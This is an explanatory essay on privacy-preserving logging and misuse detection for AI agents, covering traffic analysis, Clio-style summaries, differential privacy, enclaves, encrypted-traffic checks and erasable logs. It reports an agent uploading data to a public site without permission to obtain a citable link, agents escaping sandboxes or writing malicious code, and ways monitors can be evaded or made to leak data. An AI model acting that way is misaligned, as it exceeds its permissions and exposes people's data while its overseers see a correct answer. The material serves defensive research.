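A company could avoid all these risks by keeping no records, but then it couldn't trace a breach or tell the victims. In *Public AI App Data Exposure*, Jungco (2026) advises a company whose data has ended up in a public AI app to verify the exposure, preserve evidence, contain the damage and work out whom it has to notify. Most of that is difficult without records. A company's finding of "no evidence" that anyone copied an open database also means much more if it kept records that would have shown the copying.

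Suppose the law firm learns that criminals have broken into the compensation company. If the firm has no record of what its agents sent there, it can warn everyone involved in its injury claims and frighten many people for no reason. Or it can warn nobody, and the passenger won't know to be suspicious when a stranger phones about her epilepsy.

Agents can also leak data while appearing to do a good job. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine. It uploaded the data to a public website without permission, just to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A user who checked only the answer would have found it correct.

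Tracing a leak often doesn't require the text of the messages. Dragos could trace its stolen keys because it knew which prompt contained each key and Amazon had logged every attempt to use them. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to outside providers, responded to Dragos's findings by removing three providers and notifying customers who may have been affected. To identify those customers, it needed to know whose requests had gone to which provider, but not what the requests contained.

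The law firm could do the same with a record that an agent working on a certain case sent a large file to the compensation company at 10:42 on 14 October. The firm keeps the case file anyway, so it could look up the passenger's name there. It can therefore reasonably keep records of destinations for much longer than the text of messages.

This wouldn't work if a hijacked agent had sent something unrelated to its case, because the firm would need the text. A 30-day log would help only if somebody noticed the leak within 30 days. If such leaks usually take three months to discover, the firm could keep the text that long, or it could try to detect leaks sooner, which wouldn't give a thief anything more to steal.

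## Can misuse be detected without people reading the content?

Misuse can partly be detected without people reading the content. Software can do nearly all of the reading, and a few kinds of misuse are visible without decrypting the messages. But the methods that reveal the least about the passenger in the law firm example tend to miss the most misuse. Any method that can be used to interpret messages still requires the customer to trust someone, even if only the company that made the chip.

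### What timing and size reveal

A model produces its answer one token at a time, and most services send each token, or a small batch, as soon as it is ready. TLS scrambles the text but hardly changes its length:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet company or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, sees a stream of packets whose sizes and timing follow the words of the answer. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much this reveals. They took 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one to a model 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted replies. They did this for 28 models. For a dozen of them, the software scored above 98% on a measure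 that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is less reliable than it sounds, because their figures imply that they tested the software on only about 2,300 harmless questions. One false alarm among those would have cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100% to under 5%. The study is strong evidence that conversation topics leak, but weaker evidence that a government could reliably pick out one conversation in 10,000.

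OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences before the study came out, while other providers declined or never replied. A provider can add random padding, send tokens in batches or insert dummy packets. In the researchers' main comparison, each defence lowered the software's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 points, and dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

Encrypted traffic can also reveal what kind of work agents are doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from teams of two to five agents doing ten kinds of work, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. Their software identified the kind of work up to 90.7% of the time from encrypted traffic alone, and it could still recognise tasks from only one agent's traffic. The test was easier than real eavesdropping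 because the software chose from a known list of ten kinds of work and every agent ran the same small model.

An employer could use the same signals to look for misuse. Li and colleagues intended their traffic recordings for this purpose, and their results depend heavily on the kind of misuse. Four of the methods they tested caught nearly every agent attacking a website, but none writing malicious code or trying to escape a restricted environment. An attack on a website produces a burst of scans and strange requests, while an agent writing malicious code sends much the same traffic as one writing ordinary code, because the harm is in the text.

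One of the better methods caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless ones. That is a good result for software that reads none of the content, but its false-alarm rate of about 1% is ten times the rate that overwhelmed the reviewers in the earlier calculation.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists further drawbacks. The employer needs a recording point on the network and separately trained software for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability, and it does not identify the user responsible. The paper also warns that inferring topics comes close to reading content, and a company may have chosen metadata to avoid doing that.

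The Dublin firm could justify a metadata log fairly easily because the passenger hardly appeared in it. That is still true of a list of destinations, times and total sizes. But someone might work out from a packet-by-packet recording that a solicitor had been asking about epilepsy, so the firm should keep the list and not make the recording.

### Summaries of many conversations

A provider can also let a model read everything and show its staff only the broad patterns. Anthropic described such a system in 2024, called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

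1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. The system drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and short description for each of the others.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

Analysts then see groups such as people debugging code or asking about elder care. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, the system recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

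Clio found misuse that checks on single conversations would have missed, including a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines without breaking the rules in any individual conversation. Clio also showed Anthropic that its safety filters were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs and discussions of creatures' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. Reviewers open fewer innocent conversations when such mistakes are corrected, which may be Clio's greatest benefit to privacy.

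But when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and can link the results to individual accounts. Authorised staff may then read the flagged conversations. Clio therefore narrows down what people read, but they still need to read some conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, since it looks for patterns across many conversations.

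Telling a model to leave out private information is also a weak guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built their own copy of Clio and gave it invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones on other subjects. Their hypothetical attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the collection, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the summaries. With the most vulnerable set of models, the attack gave a confident answer for 65% of patients, and nearly all of those answers were right. With Anthropic's models, it gave a confident answer for 17%.

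The attack became much harder in a larger collection. With Anthropic's models and 100,000 conversations, it worked on only 2% of patients, even when the attacker knew five symptoms. The privacy check did not help, because the model approved all 163 summaries from which the researchers had extracted a disease.

In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with the system, and reported that independent testers had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could plant conversations. The attack is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone. But it used a copy of the system and invented patients, so it doesn't show that anyone's secrets have leaked.

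### A limit on what the summary can reveal

Differential privacy replaces those instructions with a mathematical limit. Suppose someone runs an analysis M on a collection of conversations D, and then on D′, which is the same except that one conversation is missing. The analysis includes some random noise, so its results vary. It is differentially private if, for any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

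and if the same is true with D and D′ swapped. The number ε limits how much difference one conversation can make, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, then apart from δ, including the solicitor's conversation about the passenger can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Someone who reads the result learns almost nothing about the passenger from it.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system like Clio that meets this definition. The system adds noise when it groups the conversations and when it counts keywords from a fixed list. The model that writes the final descriptions receives only the chosen keywords, so it can't copy secrets from the conversations.

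Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania. With ε set to 25 and Anthropic's models, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% for Clio. This is encouraging, and the noise evidently gave more protection than the formal limit, which guarantees almost nothing at this setting because e²⁵ is about 72 billion. With ε at 50, the attack on one set of models was again right every time. A smaller ε would protect people better, but Urania already loses some topics at these loose settings.

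The loss of rare topics is a serious problem for anyone looking for misuse. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, describe a newer system that produces an artificial table with similar statistics to the real conversations. Before it publishes a category that it found in the data, the noisy count for that category has to exceed a threshold:

threshold = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 10 and δ is 1 in 100,000, the threshold is 1 + 10 × 4.26, or about 44. A category that occurs in only one conversation then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing. This protects the passenger, but it also hides a lone attacker. SHIP prompts a model to suggest rare categories that the count may have missed, which helps only with kinds of misuse that the model can already describe.

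Differential privacy is suited to measuring whether a kind of fraud is becoming more common, but it can't be used to identify which account is responsible, because it limits what anyone can learn about an individual conversation. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, and becomes much weaker for a person who has had hundreds.

Differential privacy protects people from whoever sees the results, but not from the provider, which still has to read the original conversations to produce the summary. Chen and colleagues mention a Google system that addresses this by summarising the conversations inside a secure enclave.

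### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a computer that even the computer's own operating system can't read or alter. Before a customer sends it any data, it can prove which program it is running. This proof is called attestation:

1. When the enclave starts, the computer calculates a hash of the exact program inside it, known as the measurement.
2. The customer's software sends the enclave a fresh random number.
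3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, the random number and a fingerprint of the enclave's encryption key.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. The random number shows that the statement is new. The fingerprint shows that the encrypted connection ends inside this enclave and not in some other program on the same computer.
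5. If everything matches, the customer's software sends the data.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, used this method to seal routers, which pass agents' requests on to a choice of AI providers. The operator of an ordinary router can read every prompt, as with any gateway, and can also change the model's reply. For example, the operator could replace the name of a software package with that of a malicious one, which the agent would then install.

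In the sealed design, the enclave contains only the code that carries messages. Billing and the choice of account stay outside, where the operator can manage them. A small program on the agent's machine sends a request only after attestation succeeds. The list of permitted destinations is part of the measured program, so the operator can't redirect messages.

Sealing the router in an enclave adds little delay. For a small request, the sealed router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same router without an enclave. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, so an agent with a long context would wait longer. Even that is short compared with the model call, which took about a second.

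Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless, so the customer has to trust whoever checked the code. Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles messages to 851 lines so that customers could have it reviewed. When the researchers planted ten flaws, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The operator must also publish each version in a public log, which makes it hard to give one customer a different program from everyone else.

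The operator still sees the account, the number of tokens, and the size and timing of every message. Xie and colleagues point out that the operator is therefore better placed than an ordinary eavesdropper to infer what people are discussing. The enclave could add padding that the operator can't turn off, but the prototype doesn't. The AI provider reads the prompts as usual.

The sealed router also does nothing to detect misuse. It keeps no copy of messages and would have delivered the passenger's diagnosis in a request to the law firm's AI provider. To detect misuse, somebody would have to put a monitor in an enclave too, where it could read the text and send out only a short alert. If OpenAI and Anthropic did this for Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers could check some of the promises they now have to take on trust.

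A monitor is much harder to review than 851 lines of code because it is usually a model with millions or billions of numerical settings, and nobody can tell what it will flag by reading them. Attestation could usefully show that the monitor is the one an auditor tested last month, but it could not show that the monitor flags only what the provider says it does.

Alerts can also leak information. If each alert has one of 20 categories and one of five severities, the monitor has 101 possible outputs, including "no alert", and can reveal up to about 6.7 bits per message. A dishonest provider could train the monitor to report category 12 whenever a message mentions a merger. Using fewer categories or limiting how many alerts the monitor may send would reduce how much alerts can leak.

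### Attacks on the hardware

Enclaves also depend on secrets stored in the chip, and several attacks in 2025 showed that someone with physical access can obtain them. In *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester and colleagues defeated the protection of both Intel's and AMD's enclaves by placing a device costing about $50 between a server's processor and its memory. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000 to attack newer servers and extract secret keys that Intel's hardware uses for attestation.

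A stolen attestation key is especially serious because the attacker can use it to forge the signed statement. The customer's software would then send the passenger's report to an ordinary computer that the attacker has disguised as an enclave, and every check would succeed. The attacker may not need access to the server the law firm normally uses, since a key from another genuine machine could be enough.

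Intel and AMD say their enclaves are not meant to prevent physical attacks, and Xie and colleagues also exclude these attacks. This is reasonable if the computer is in a guarded data centre run by a company that the customer trusts. It is much less reasonable if the router's operator owns the computer, because the enclave is supposed to keep the operator out. Xie and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's enclaves, so the operator has no access to the hardware, but the customer must trust Amazon instead.

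An enclave is still much better than a promise, because it stops a curious employee or an intruder who has broken into the operating system. Both are more common threats than someone attaching a device to the memory. A customer can reduce the remaining risk by accepting attestation only from machines it knows are in a particular data centre.

### Testing traffic without decrypting it

Cryptographic methods can sometimes check a message without any program reading it, not even one inside an enclave. *BlindBox* (2015), by Sherry, Lan and colleagues, lets a gateway search encrypted traffic for forbidden phrases. The sender's software cuts each message into short pieces and sends a specially encrypted copy of each piece alongside the normal TLS traffic. During setup, the gateway receives copies of its forbidden phrases encrypted with the same key, without learning the key or revealing the list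 to the sender. A match between an encrypted piece and an encrypted phrase shows that the message contains the phrase.

Setting up one connection took 97 seconds with about 3,000 rules. A company might accept that for a connection that stays open all day, but not for an agent that visits a new website every few seconds. The method also assumes that at least one end is honest, because if both cheat, the encrypted pieces may be unrelated to the real message.

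*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) uses a different method, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The sender's computer proves to the gateway that an encrypted message obeys a rule, such as "this is not a request for the address of a blocked website". The gateway learns nothing else. The system works with ordinary TLS 1.3, so the website doesn't need to change anything. The gateway could check a proof in 2 to 5 milliseconds, but the sender took several seconds to create one.

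*Zombie* (2024), by Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, describes a later system that did most of the computation between requests and cut the added delay to less than 0.3 seconds. It can also test for patterns of characters, so an agent could use it to prove that a message contains nothing that looks like a card number.

A diagnosis has no such pattern. To judge whether a message discloses one, the sender would have to run a language model on the message and prove that the model had given the right answer, and the proof has to account for billions of multiplications. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) did this for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, the Dublin firm's 20,000 messages a day would need about 208 machines running around the clock. Faster methods have probably appeared since, but checking every message as it passes would require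 a very large speedup.

Speed is one obstacle, and evasion is another. To prove that a message passes a test, the sender needs to know the test, so a person who wants to misuse the agent can keep rewording the message in private until it passes. An agent can also encrypt a secret before putting it in the message, so that a word search won't find it. Even a successful check discloses a little about the message, such as that it contains no card number. This disclosure would violate the strict definition of end-to-end encryption that Knodel and colleagues use, though it is easier to accept if the sender has agreed to the check.

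A firm that controls the agent's machine can take the simpler route of checking messages there before encrypting them. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that runs beside an agent and compares the data the agent sends out with its stated privacy policy. The paper reports that agents based on several leading models did not refuse to pass US social security numbers to outside tools, and that its tool blocked the transfers. This wouldn't work against a user who can switch the tool off. Checks on encrypted traffic make most sense where the inspector controls neither end, as with a relay that carries messages between two companies' agents.

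### Logs that can forget

If the firm stores messages for investigators, it must also be able to delete them without making the log look tampered with. A hash chain can allow this if it never includes the messages themselves.

For each record i, the firm's software creates an encryption key k(i) and a long random value r(i). It encrypts the message m(i) with the key and stores the encrypted copy. It then calculates a commitment, using a hash function H:

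c(i) = H(r(i), m(i))

The commitment fixes the message without revealing it. The software adds it to the chain:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), c(i))

If an auditor needs to know what record 42 contained, the firm supplies the message and the random value r(42), and the auditor checks that they produce c(42). If the firm has to erase the record, it destroys k(42) and r(42) and keeps c(42).

A toy version shows why the chain still works. In place of a real hash, multiply the last chain value by 10, add the new commitment, and take the remainder after dividing by 97:

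| Record | Commitment | Chain value |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 15 | 50 |
| 42, the passenger's report | 23 | 38 |
| 43 | 61 | 53 |

For record 42, 10 × 50 + 23 is 523, which leaves a remainder of 38 when divided by 97. For record 43, 10 × 38 + 61 is 441, which leaves 53. After the firm destroys the key and random value for record 42, the commitment 23 is still in the log, so an auditor still gets 38 and 53. But if someone replaces the report with a false record whose commitment is 24, the results become 39 and 63, and an auditor who had written down 53 would notice the change.

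The random value prevents an attacker from recovering a short message by guessing, which a plain hash can allow. If r(42) is 256 bits long, an attacker would have to try more than 10⁷⁷ values of it for each guess at the message. Even the law firm can no longer link its own copy of the report to the commitment. The commitment is therefore a better candidate for anonymous data than a plain hash, though the firm would also have to remove any label in the log that names the passenger.

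Destroying the key makes any forgotten copies of the encrypted message unreadable, including those on old backups, but only if the backups don't also contain the key and random value. At 32 bytes each, the keys and random values for the Dublin firm's 5 million messages a year would take up about 320 megabytes, which is small enough to store separately and delete reliably. The firm would need to guard this file, because losing it would make the whole log unreadable.

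An auditor can't tell from the chain whether the firm destroyed a key or just hid a copy. The chain also doesn't stop the firm from rewriting every record from 42 onwards and calculating new values. To prevent that, the firm should send the latest chain value to an outsider every day.

Public logs like the one in Xie and colleagues' design offer a stronger version of this protection. They usually arrange the hashes in a tree, so checking one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes instead of a pass through the whole chain. The operator can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's. Outside observers still need to compare the logs they receive, in case the operator shows different versions to different people.

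### Keys that open one record at a time

A guilty firm could use erasure to destroy evidence, or open records it has no good reason to read. Splitting the log's key with Shamir's secret sharing helps with both problems, but anyone who combines two shares gets the whole key and can read every record.

Threshold decryption avoids this by never putting the key together. Take the earlier example, in which the secret is 7, the firm's share is 12 and the provider's is 17. For each record, the software picks a new random number y, stores gʸ next to the record, and uses g⁷ʸ to lock the record's own key. As in the TLS key exchange, g is a public number and the real arithmetic is modulo a large prime. To open the record, the firm raises gʸ to the power of 12 and the provider raises it to the power of 17. They square the first result and divide it by the second:

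(g¹²ʸ)² ÷ g¹⁷ʸ = g²⁴ʸ⁻¹⁷ʸ = g⁷ʸ

This unlocks one record. Neither party has revealed its share, and the next record has a different y, so they have to cooperate again to open it. The provider can count the records the firm has asked to open and refuse if the number looks unreasonable. It can do this without seeing the passenger's report, because the firm can do the final step on its own machine.

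Two parties who conspire can still open anything, and an urgent investigation has to wait until a second party responds. The method also doesn't suit routine monitoring, since somebody would have to approve 20,000 openings a day. A monitor therefore has to read each message, either on the agent's machine or in an enclave, before the firm locks it.
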